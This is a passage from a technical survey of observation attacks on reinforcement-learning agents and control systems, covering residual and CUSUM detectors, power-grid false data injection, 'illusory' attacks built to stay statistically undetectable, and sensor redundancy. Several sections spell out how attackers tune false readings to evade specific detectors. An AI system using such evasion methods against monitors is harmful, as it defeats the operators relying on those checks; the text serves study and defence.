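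A residual can indicate that something is wrong without identifying the cause. If someone opens an extra drain in the water tank, the level may stay at 1.0 metres while the pump runs, giving a residual of −1 centimetre, the same as with a frozen gauge. The controller should trust the gauge when the drain is open but not when the gauge is frozen. A detector that performs well on changes to the environment may therefore be a useful alarm for false observations, but the alarm isn't enough to decide what the agent should do next.

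The way researchers measure success can also make a detector look better than it is. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the tests by Haider and colleagues, each disturbance starts at a random time and lasts until the end of the episode, so abnormal steps come later on average. If the starting times are spread evenly, a detector that reports only the time elapsed in the episode would get an AUC of 0.83. This doesn't mean that their detector relies on elapsed time, and in their example its prediction errors rise sharply when the disturbance begins. But if a detector's score drifts upwards over an episode, an AUC of 0.83 is weak evidence that it recognises disturbances. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution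 Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the problem by comparing each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed run that has the same random seed.

### Unusual activity inside the policy

A detector can also work without predictions. *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, describes one that looks for unusual activity inside the policy's network. The agent drives on a simulated motorway and observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Its network has two layers of 256 units, and the detector checks whether their outputs are far from those recorded during normal driving. The policy computes these outputs anyway, so the detector adds little computation.

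Three attacks forced the car to keep braking, keep accelerating or keep changing lanes. Of eleven standard methods for finding outliers, each trained only on 500 samples of normal driving, nine reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on all three attacks, and the other two scored between 0.90 and 0.94.

These figures are for the largest budget tested, a Euclidean length of 3.0. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so a change of that length can move nine inputs across their full range. Smaller changes should be harder to detect.

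To test whether detection would prevent crashes, the researchers set the false alarm rate to 10% and ended each drive at the first alarm, as if the car had stopped safely in the emergency lane. They report that this prevented the crashes that the attacks had caused. However, some of this safety could come from stopping often. A drive in this simulator can last 40 steps, and if false alarms were independent, only 1.5% of undisturbed drives would reach the fortieth step without one. The real share would be higher if false alarms come in clusters, as they probably do. These tests are also weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacks were designed only to force an action, without regard to the detector.

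### Detecting and then repairing

An agent that cannot stop safely needs a usable observation after a detector raises an alarm. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks to provide one, without changing the policy. Both are autoencoders, which compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, and both have a memory of earlier observations.

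The detector trains only on normal observations, so it learns to reconstruct those well. It reports an attack if any number in the observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation and passes it to the policy. To train the denoiser, the researchers altered stored observations from normal runs with two known attacks, so they did not have to let a robot fall over to collect the data.

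The defence worked well on five simulated robots against four attacks, including two that the denoiser had not been trained on. The detector missed fewer than 4% of altered observations. In normal operation it was right at least 95% of the time, and the agents kept between 91% and 100% of their normal return. The table gives results for PPO agents under an attacker trained in the same way as SA-RL.

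| Robot | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Change if the attacker knows of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,201 | 247 | 3,068 | −12% |
| Walker | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 | −16% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,634 | 833 | 3,765 | +17% |
| Ant | 5,538 | 558 | 4,574 | +11% |
| Humanoid | 4,429 | 415 | 3,630 | +1% |

Unusually, this study tests an attacker who knows both networks (last column). Such an attacker can treat the denoiser as part of the policy and search for observations that also keep the detector's score low. The largest further loss across all 40 combinations of robot, learning algorithm and attack was 28%.

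In 23 of the 40 combinations, however, the agent scored higher against the attacker who knew of the defence, in one case by 63%. These results cannot be the worst case, because an attacker who knows of the defence can still use the old attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the need to fool the policy and the detector at once, and to randomness in both added networks. But an attacker with more computing time could average over many random draws and search for longer. The 28% is therefore a minimum for what a well-informed attacker could do, and the defence may be weaker than these tests suggest.

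### How coordinated lies pass a residual test

Power-grid engineers have known for longer how an attacker can defeat a residual test. A control centre cannot measure everything in a grid, so a program called a state estimator works out the grid's condition from the available meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a standard linear model:

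$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ lists the meter readings, $x$ lists the unknown quantities that describe the state, $e$ is the measurement error, and the matrix $H$ describes how the readings depend on the state. The estimator finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best. If the length of the residual, $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, exceeds a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

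Take three meters that measure $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. If $x_1 = 20$ and $x_2 = 30$, error-free meters read 20, 30 and 50.

- The attacker adds 5 to the first meter alone, and the readings become 25, 30 and 50. No state fits them, since 25 and 30 don't add up to 50. The best compromise is $x_1 = 23.3$ and $x_2 = 28.3$, which leaves each meter off by 1.7 and gives the residual a length of 2.9. A threshold of 2 would catch this.
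- The attacker adds 5 to the first and third meters, and the readings become 25, 30 and 55. These fit $x_1 = 25$ and $x_2 = 30$ perfectly. The residual is zero, as it was before the attack, and the estimate of $x_1$ is wrong by 5.

The general rule is that an attacker can add $Hc$ to the readings for any list of errors $c$. The best-fitting state then becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

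The attack does not change the residual, whatever the meters' errors and however large $c$ is, because the test measures whether the readings are consistent with one another, and the false readings are consistent. In the example, $c = (5, 0)$ and $Hc = (5, 0, 5)$.

The attacker needs to know $H$, which depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and must control the right meters. With $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, control of any $m - n + 1$ meters always allows some attack of this kind, so any two of the three meters in the example are enough. An attacker who controls only the first two could add 5 to one and subtract 5 from the other, and the third reading would still fit.

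Real grids have many more meters, but the attacker may need only a few of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that 10 well-chosen meters were usually enough to introduce a specific error into a specific quantity. Four were enough if the attacker didn't mind which quantity was wrong. An attacker who instead controlled a random 30% of the meters could mount an attack about 60% of the time. The researchers stress that power companies usually keep the grid's configuration secret and that tampering with meters is difficult.

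The victim here is a state estimator, which solves equations, and not a learned agent.

### When false data are too clean

Since 2009, researchers have trained machine-learning detectors on the readings themselves. An attack that adds $Hc$ leaves the residual unchanged, but it can move the readings away from the patterns of normal operation, such as how demand in different places usually rises and falls together. Some recent detectors use graph neural networks, which account for the grid's layout.

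Attackers can also train neural networks. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, tested three attacks that learn from past readings to generate complete sets of false readings without knowing $H$. The usual residual test detected at most 5% of them, about the same as its false alarm rate. A neural-network detector trained on the older attacks detected nearly all of those attacks but almost none of the generated ones. Two other types of learned detector caught only some of the generated attacks.

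The researchers then noticed that the generated readings fit the equations too well. The attackers' networks train by minimising the squared difference between their output and real readings. Because the networks cannot predict each meter's random error, the output that minimises this difference leaves most of the error out. In the three-meter example, real readings might be 20.3, 29.8 and 50.4, while a generator might produce 25.0, 30.0 and 55.0.

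The usual test raises an alarm only if the residual is too large, but Liu, Wu and Liu also raise one if it is too small. They measure the residual's size by $J$, the sum of the squared residuals, each scaled by its meter's normal error. On a small test grid, $J$ was typically about 40 for normal readings and between 2 and 10 for the generated attacks. Their test accepted values from 25 to 60. It caught 89% to 93% of the attacks on this grid and 99% on a larger one, with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

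Standard methods for finding outliers caught at most 6% of the same attacks. They look for data far from the normal examples, but readings with too little noise can lie closer to the centre than real ones do. The two-sided test caught only 70% to 88% of one attack when the meters' errors were correlated or did not follow the usual bell curve. It also cannot detect the attack from 2009, which leaves the residual unchanged, including its noise.

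The attackers in these tests followed their original methods and did not try to restore the missing noise. Liu, Wu and Liu leave adaptive attackers for future work. An attacker can keep the noise by altering the real readings instead of replacing them. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) does this with a generator that learns approximate relations between power and voltage from the sensors the attacker controls. The generator needs neither the grid's layout nor access to the detectors.

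In simulations of a 300-bus grid (a bus is a junction where lines, generators or users connect), the attacker controlled between 10% and 100% of the sensors. On average, the attack evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time and the usual residual test 83% of the time. The researchers don't report a test for residuals that are too small, but such a test has less to detect when an attack keeps the meters' real errors.

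### Attackers who know the detector

A detection rate describes a detector together with a particular attack, and it can collapse when the attack changes, as it did for the detectors trained on older grid attacks. An attacker who knows the detector will look for the most harmful attack that causes no alarm. With CUSUM, that means solving

$$\min_{\text{attack}} \; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad S_t \le \tau \text{ at every step},$$

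where $G$ is the agent's return. The solution to this problem determines how much a detector protects the agent, and tests with unaware attackers don't measure it. Carlini and Wagner had already demonstrated the danger for image classifiers in 2017, when they bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples.

Lin and colleagues considered two ways an attacker could adapt to their detector. The attacker could start altering frames earlier, so that the predictor's input is false too, or could search for frames that make the predictor output a harmful frame. They argued that starting earlier would make the attack easier to spot, and said they knew of no predictor that could produce a harmful frame, but they tested neither approach. Longer attacks are easier to spot only if each false frame adds some evidence, and an attacker could aim for frames that are consistent with one another.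 In the extreme case, where the false observations have the same statistics as normal ones, no detector can do better than chance.

In the water tank example, an attacker who knows that the allowance is 0.6 centimetres can set each reported level exactly that far below the prediction. While the pump runs, the reported level rises by 0.4 centimetres per step and the actual level by 1 centimetre. The running sum never grows, so the detector raises no alarm, whatever its threshold. The gap between the reported and actual levels widens by 0.6 centimetres at every step, whether or not the pump is on. Starting from 1.0 metres, the water reaches the upper limit of 1.6 metres after 67 steps, when the controller receives a level of about 1.2 metres. This takes eleven minutes, one minute longer than with a frozen gauge and no detector.

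A smaller allowance would slow the attacker down. But the five residuals from the working gauge average 0.5 centimetres, so with an allowance of 0.4 the sum would tend to climb even without an attack, and would eventually cross any threshold and cause a false alarm. To lower the allowance safely, the operator would need a more accurate gauge or a better model of the tank. A separate measurement that the attacker cannot alter would help more, because the true water level rises by 60 centimetres during the attack.

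## Can a false stream of observations be impossible to detect?

An attacker who keeps each reported water level exactly 0.6 centimetres below its prediction never triggers the tank's CUSUM alarm. But a test that checks whether errors fall on both sides of the prediction, as they normally do, would quickly expose the attack. Ten low readings in a row have a one in 1,024 chance of occurring normally, and ten readings take less than two minutes.

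*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who aim to evade every possible test, not just one detector. It defines attacks that do harm while the statistics of everything the agent observes stay close or identical to what they would be without an attack.

### Harm under a limit on detectability

Call the full list of an agent's observations and actions in one episode its *record*, $\tau$. Even without an attack, records differ between episodes, for example because the starting position varies. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a record in normal operation and $Q(\tau)$ its probability under an attack. The KL divergence measures how different the two distributions are:

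$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero only if every record is exactly as likely with the attack as without it. An *ε-illusory attack* is the solution to

$$\min_{\text{attack}}\; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $G$ is the victim's true return. An attack that changes some observations and still has zero divergence is a *perfect* illusory attack.

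Harmful illusions are possible because the record doesn't contain the true state. The water in the tank can rise to any level without being detected, as long as the reported levels keep their normal probabilities. Unlike the strongest attacker in the SA-MDP, this attacker needs memory, because each false observation has to fit the earlier false ones and the agent's actions.

### An illusion in one step

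Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with an episode that lasts one step. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, one of which is correct in A and the other in B. Let the correct action earn 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and let a wrong action earn nothing. These rewards reproduce the returns that the paper gives. Without an attack, the agent always chooses correctly and earns

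$$\tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = 1$$

on average. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to zero, but the agent then observes A in two thirds of the episodes instead of one third. Anyone who counts over many episodes will notice.

To keep the observation frequencies normal, the attacker always shows A as B and shows B as A at random half the time. The agent then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before. The agent earns a reward only when the state is B and the attacker shows it as B, so its average return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

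| Attack | Agent observes A | Agent observes B | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always show the wrong state | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusion | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The attacker gives up 1/6 of a point per episode to stay undetectable. A small tolerance recovers part of this. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ nats, the attacker can show B as A about 65% of the time, which lowers the return to 0.12. Always showing the wrong state has a divergence of $\tfrac13 \ln 2 \approx 0.23$ nats. (The paper reports about 0.11 for its unrestricted attack, so its measurement may use a different scale.)

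### How often any test must fail

A test divides all possible records into those that cause an alarm and those that don't. Let $R$ be the set that causes an alarm. The false alarm rate is $\alpha = P(R)$, the probability of such a record in normal operation. The miss rate is $\beta = 1 - Q(R)$. Adding the two gives

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big[Q(R) - P(R)\big].$$

A good test therefore needs a set of records that is much more likely under attack than in normal operation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this difference to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)/2}$ for every possible set. It follows that

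$$\alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

At zero divergence, the two error rates add up to at least 1, so a test with 3% false alarms misses at least 97% of attacks. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, they add up to at least 0.9, and the same test misses at least 87%. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a different inequality,

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

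which is stricter in this case and puts the miss rate at 92% or more.

These limits hold even for a defender who knows exactly how the attacker chooses false observations, but they apply to a single record. If an operator collects 100 independent episodes under the same attack, the total divergence is 100 × 0.02 = 2 nats. The first bound's minimum for the sum of the error rates then falls to zero, so that bound no longer limits detection.

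Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, some episodes can look abnormal. An attacker could show the agent something physically impossible in just under 2% of episodes and normal observations in the rest, and the divergence would still be below 0.02 nats.

### Small leaks add up

The divergence of a record is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given what came before. If the episode is long and $\varepsilon$ is small, the attacker can therefore add very little divergence at any one step.

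Suppose that demand for the tank's water varies slightly, so that each step's change in level has an independent random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ centimetres, and the gauge itself is accurate. An attacker who lowers every reported change by $\delta$ adds a divergence of

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

per step. The attack on the CUSUM rule used $\delta = 0.6$ centimetres. Even if the attacker kept the natural errors and only shifted them, this would add 0.72 nats per step. By the time the gap between the true and reported levels reached 40 centimetres, after 67 steps, the total would be 48 nats, and a well-designed test would almost certainly have caught the attack.

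To stay within 0.02 nats over the same 67 steps, the attacker could shift each change by only 0.012 centimetres, for a total gap of 0.8 centimetres. The largest possible gap grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a gap of 40 centimetres would take 160,000 steps, or more than 18 days.

Reversing the random errors works much better for the attacker than a steady drift. If demand leaves the water 0.3 centimetres higher than expected, the attacker reports a change 0.3 centimetres lower than expected. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the reported errors have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the divergence is zero. But the gap between the true and reported levels changes by twice the error at each step. After $n$ steps, the gap is typically $\sqrt{n}$ centimetres, so it reaches 40 centimetres after about 1,600 steps, or four and a half hours. The attacker can't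 choose whether the tank ends up too full or too empty, but both break the limits.

### What a perfect illusion requires

This attack works even if the agent knows the starting level, because later levels are random. Now suppose that demand is constant and that workers fill the tank to exactly 1.0 metres before each episode. The agent can calculate every later level from its own actions, so any false reading contradicts the calculation. In general, if the next state is a fixed function $f$ of the current state and action, a stream can only pass if

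$$o_0 = s_0 \quad\text{and}\quad o_{t+1} = f(o_t, a_t).$$

The true states satisfy the same equations, so $o_t = s_t$ at every step. Any false stream can therefore be detected if the initial state is known and the dynamics are deterministic.

This changes if the starting level is unknown. Suppose the tank can start at any level between 0.9 and 1.5 metres with equal probability. The attacker reflects the first reading around 1.2 metres, so 0.9 becomes 1.5, and adds the same error to every later reading. Each starting level is as likely as its mirror image, and the reported level responds to the pump exactly as a true one would. If the true level starts at 0.9 metres, the agent keeps the pump off until the reported level falls from 1.5 to 1.2 metres, when the true level is 0.6. The water leaves its permitted range in the third of episodes that start more than 20 centimetres from 1.2 metres.

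Franzmeyer and colleagues build their perfect attacks in the same way. The attacker mirrors the first observation and runs a simulation from that false starting point, using the agent's real actions. The agent receives only the simulated observations. If the policy always chooses the same action for the same observations, the attacker may be able to replay an unused recording of a normal episode instead of running a simulator, because the agent would repeat the recorded actions.

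The attacker also has to control every observation that could reveal the truth, from before the agent learns the true state until the harm is done. If the gauge starts reporting the true level again when that level is 0.6 metres and the last false reading was 1.2, the sudden drop exposes the attack. If the attacker's simulation is slightly wrong, it leaves errors that a detector could add up over time.

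Finally, the agent must not receive its true reward. In the one-step example, an agent normally earns either 2 or 1/2, so a single reward of zero would reveal the attack, and under the perfect illusion the agent earns zero in two thirds of episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent infers its reward from its observations, so false observations also produce false rewards.

### Why agents need realism feedback

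An earlier workshop version of the research, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, shows what can happen when the attacker controls only some of the observations. Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with PPO to find an invisible goal in a grid by using a red and a blue landmark. The attacker could change only where the landmarks appeared to the agent. It learned to shift both to the north-west to lure the agent to the cell north-west of the goal.

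The landmarks stayed consistent with each other, but the walls were still in their true places. An agent with a model of the grid could have noticed that the distances between the landmarks and the walls had changed, and used the walls to reach the goal. The researchers call unaltered observations, like those of the walls, *realism feedback*. They conclude that real systems need protected sources of realism feedback and policies that seek it out.

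The workshop version also used a weaker definition of an illusion, which requires only that the observed sequence is sufficiently probable under the agent's model. In one grid, the agent starts in the top-left or the bottom-left cell. If it starts at the top, the attacker doesn't change its observations, because no consistent illusion would lead it into the lava. If it starts at the bottom, the attacker shows it a consistent false path that leads it into the lava. Because moves in this grid are deterministic, that false path must begin in the top-left cell. Each episode would look normal, but an agent that kept count would find that it never seemed to start at the bottom. The later definition, based on KL divergence, rules out this attack because it compares the frequencies of whole records.

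### Four simulated tasks

In the later paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues test illusory attacks on four simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and in Pendulum it has to hold a pendulum upright. Hopper and HalfCheetah use the robots from earlier experiments. The victims use the detector by Haider and colleagues with a CUSUM rule, which the researchers set to raise false alarms in 3% of normal episodes.

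The algorithm trains the ε-illusory attacker with a penalty for detectability, which it raises when the attack exceeds the permitted level of detectability and lowers when the attack is below it. Calculating the true divergence is too difficult for these tasks, so the algorithm instead uses the squared distance between each false observation and the one that the simulator predicts from the previous false observation and the agent's action. The researchers adjusted the permitted level to the detector's sensitivity in each task.

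The table gives the agent's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. SA-RL is the trained attacker by Zhang and colleagues, which is not trained to avoid detection. SA-RL and the ε-illusory attack both limit each change to a Euclidean length of 0.2, after scaling. The perfect illusion needs larger changes.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | ε-illusory | Perfect illusion |
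|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught almost all SA-RL attacks, but flagged illusory attacks about as rarely as normal episodes. Avoiding detection limited the damage more in some cases than in others. In CartPole, the ε-illusory attack did nearly as much damage as SA-RL, while the perfect illusion on Hopper reduced the agent's normal return by less than a third.

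Franzmeyer and colleagues also calculate the damage after counting every detected episode as harmless. On Hopper, SA-RL lowers the return by about 1,720, but only 4.4% of its episodes go undetected, which leaves an average loss of roughly 76. The ε-illusory attack lowers the return by about 1,219, and nearly all of that loss remains after the adjustment. This calculation favours the detector, because it assumes each alarm comes in time and the agent has a safe way to stop. In CartPole, where the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, SA-RL brings the pole down after about nine steps, so an alarm on the last step would be too late.

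A smaller change isn't necessarily harder to detect. In CartPole, the agent still scored 485 out of 500 under an attack that alters each observation as little as possible, with a budget of 0.05, but the detector flagged 87% of episodes. The ε-illusory attack with the same budget lowered the score to 13, and the detector flagged only 1.5% of episodes.

The learned attacks evaded this particular detector in the experiments, but another test might still find them. In their standard versions, all four simulators are deterministic after a random start, so a defender with an exact copy of the simulator could notice any prediction error larger than rounding error. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but none of the 1,000 ε-illusory ones, where about 31 alarms would be expected, so the attacked episodes differ statistically from normal ones. The false power-grid readings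 that contained too little noise had a similar weakness. Only the perfect illusions, which follow the simulator's own dynamics, avoid these problems.

### Can people see the difference?

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate-level students to watch 42 short video clips of Pendulum and CartPole. The participants first watched a normal example of each system, then said whether each clip showed the same system as the example. Nobody told them that the study was about attacks.

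The participants marked 81% of the SA-RL clips as different from the example, but only 32% of the ε-illusory clips. They also marked 34% of the normal clips as different, so they were often wrong even without an attack. The difference between the rates for ε-illusory and normal clips was not statistically significant.

With so few participants, this doesn't show that people can't tell illusory clips from normal ones. The published percentages correspond to 108 answers for each of these kinds of clip, which suggests they come from nine people rather than ten. Even if all the answers were independent, the results would be consistent with illusory clips raising suspicion anywhere from about 14 percentage points less often than normal ones to about 11 points more often. Answers from the same person are probably related, which makes the uncertainty larger. The CartPole clips were only ten frames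 long, and the participants were not experienced operators. The study does provide good evidence that SA-RL produces movements that look wrong even to beginners.

### When the attacker changes actions instead

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study the same conflict between damage and stealth for an attacker who alters the agent's actions but not its observations. Their measure of detectability is the *information rate*, the average divergence per step between the attacked and the normal transitions:

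$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{attack}}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{normal}}(\cdot|s,a)\big)\big].$$

The rate $I$ determines how quickly a defender can detect the attack. If false alarms are rare, occurring every $T$ steps on average, the best possible detector needs about $\ln(T)/I$ steps. With one false alarm per 8,640 steps, a rate of 0.21 nats per step means a delay of about 43 steps, and a rate of 0.02 means about 450. For a plant that runs continuously, the rate is a better measure than a limit on the whole episode, because any constant rate above zero eventually exceeds such a limit.

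Russo and Proutiere tested their attacks on a simulated inventory, where the agent orders stock without knowing future demand. One attack was limited in how much it could change each order, and the other was limited in its information rate. The two did similar damage, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect. The best attacks under an information-rate limit are generally random, because a mixture of altered orders can resemble ordinary variation in demand more closely than one fixed alteration can. Russo and Proutiere also give a method for finding the least detectable attack that causes a chosen amount of damage, and a defender could use this method to compare policies.

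An action attack can't produce a harmful perfect illusion in this setting. If the information rate is zero, every state and action the agent encounters has its normal probability. The agent's reward depends only on those true states and its chosen actions, so its average reward is normal too. This restriction doesn't apply to an observation attack, because the agent doesn't observe the states in which the harm occurs.

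### Later work on stealth

More recent attacks often try to avoid detection in other ways. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SHIFT, which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to create false game screens. SHIFT requires each false screen to be close to a valid one and is designed to keep it consistent with earlier screens, but it doesn't limit how much the pixels change. An attacker can therefore change what the screen means, such as where an object is, without adding visible noise. But valid screens in a plausible order can still appear abnormally often or rarely, as the start cells did in the grid example.

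*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its attack against two detectors and reports that it effectively evades both in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. This doesn't show that other detectors would miss the attack.

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare attacks, including an illusory one, on DreamerV3, an agent that acts on an internal summary of past images. The illusory attack lowered the agent's return by 16.5% on a walking task and by 23.8% in Pong, compared with 26.1% and 85.7% for their own attack. These results are little help in judging the main advantage of illusory attacks. All the attackers could change each pixel only slightly, so they could not replace the screen with a different valid one, and the researchers did not test whether a detector could find the attacks. Each figure also comes from only five episodes.

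*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tests an attacker who tries to avoid a detector, on systems that generate images of the future before they act. At the larger attack budgets, the detector separated normal from attacked cases perfectly. When the attacker also tried to evade it, the detector did worse than chance, but the measured corruption of the generated images fell from 0.279 to 0.064. The paper concludes that an attacker can escape this detector only by giving up the corruption. That may be true of small changes that push a system towards unnatural images, but it isn't true of all false observations. A mirrored water level, for example, is as natural as the true one, so a detector that looks for unnatural data has no basis for rejecting it.

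## When can extra sensors or active tests establish the true state?

A mirrored water level can pass every test of the gauge's own readings, but comparing it with a second gauge that the attacker cannot reach would immediately reveal the discrepancy. With enough sensors, a controller can identify which readings are true. It can also run an active test by changing something in the system and checking that the sensor's readings respond. Both approaches rely on limits to what the attacker controls or knows.

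### Two thermometers, then three

Suppose two thermometers measure the same constant temperature without random errors, and one reads 20 degrees while the other reads 80. At least one reading is false, but we can't tell which from these two readings alone. If a third thermometer also reads 20, and at most one of the three readings is false, then the true temperature is 20, because any other temperature would make both readings of 20 false.

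The same reasoning works for $p$ thermometers when the attacker controls at most $s$ of them:

- If $p > s$, the controller can notice any false reading. At least one thermometer shows the true temperature, so a false reading disagrees with it. An attacker who controls all $p$ can make them agree on a false temperature.
- If $p > 2s$, the controller can recover the true temperature. At least $p - s$ thermometers show the true value and at most $s$ show a false one, so the true value has a majority.

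| Thermometers | False ones the controller can always notice | False ones it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derive the limit in the last column as a special case of a result for control systems. They note that the same condition applies to error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a partly garbled message.

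The controller also has to combine the readings in a way that limits the effect of a false one. If the thermometers read 20, 20 and 80, and the 80 is false, the average is 40, and the attacker can move it anywhere by changing the false reading. The median (the middle value) stays at 20 whatever the false thermometer shows.

### Sensors with ordinary errors

Working sensors rarely agree exactly, so a controller can't rely on counting identical readings. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor works. With $n$ sensors, of which at most $f$ are false, the true value must lie in at least $n - f$ intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest values that lie in at least $n - f$ intervals and returns the range between them. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of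 sensors.

For example, three gauges might each measure the same level to within two centimetres. Gauge A gives 1.18 to 1.22 metres and gauge B gives 1.20 to 1.24. Gauge C, which the attacker controls, gives 1.58 to 1.62. Only levels from 1.20 to 1.22 lie in two intervals, so that range is the result and the false gauge has no effect.

An attacker can do better by making the error smaller. If C gives 1.23 to 1.27, levels from 1.23 to 1.24 also lie in two intervals, and the result becomes 1.20 to 1.24. This range still contains the true level, but its midpoint has moved from 1.21 to 1.22, so a policy that receives the midpoint gets a slightly false observation. The method reduces an attack of any size to one with a small budget. Such an attack is harmless for the tank but might not be for a policy like those of the simulated robots.

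A small change in a reading can also make Marzullo's result jump. If C's interval starts at exactly 1.240 metres, it touches B's, and the result extends to 1.240. If C's interval starts a millimetre higher, the two no longer touch, and the top of the result drops to 1.220. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that the interval always contains the true value. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result.

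A false sensor can also report a very wide interval. If C's interval covers the whole tank, every level in A's or B's interval lies in at least two intervals. The result widens to 1.18–1.24, which is wider than either true reading. Marzullo shows that four sensors are needed to keep one such sensor from making the result wider than every true reading. Alternatively, a controller programmed with the expected width of a working gauge's interval can discard the wide one.

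The designer must then decide how the controller should respond to an interval. Marzullo's example is a reaction vessel whose relief valve must open above a certain pressure. If the valve opens whenever any pressure in the interval is too high, it will sometimes open unnecessarily, but it will never stay shut when the true pressure is too high. The tank's controller could likewise stop the pump once the top of the interval reaches 1.6 metres.

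### Different sensors on a changing system

Most plants have sensors that measure different things, and their state changes over time. Engineers often describe such a plant with a linear model:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $y_t$ lists the sensor readings, and the matrices $A$ and $C$ describe how the state changes and how the readings depend on it. The attack $e_t$ is zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control and can take any value for the others. The model leaves out known commands, such as those to a pump, because they only add a known amount.

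A system is *observable* if, without an attack, two different states never produce the same readings over time. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) prove that a controller can recover the state despite false readings from $s$ sensors exactly when the system would stay observable after losing any $2s$ sensors.

The number is $2s$ because two different states might explain the same data, each with its own set of at most $s$ false sensors. The sensors outside both sets, which are all but at most $2s$, would then be accurate under either explanation and still fail to tell the states apart. This cannot happen if the system stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. Conversely, if removing some $2s$ sensors leaves the system unobservable, an attacker who controls $s$ of those sensors can produce readings that equally fit a false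 state with the other $s$ under attack. The two thermometers are the simplest case.

Now let the tank receive a steady inflow of unknown size. Its state has two variables, the level $h$ and the change per step $v$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t.$$

Without an attack, a single level gauge can establish the tank's state, because two consecutive readings give both $h$ and $v$. A flow meter alone can't, because it measures only $v$. Suppose the tank has two gauges and one flow meter, and at most one of the three gives false readings.

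| Sensor | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge A (cm) | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| Gauge B (cm) | 150 | 151 | 152 |
| Flow meter (cm per step) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

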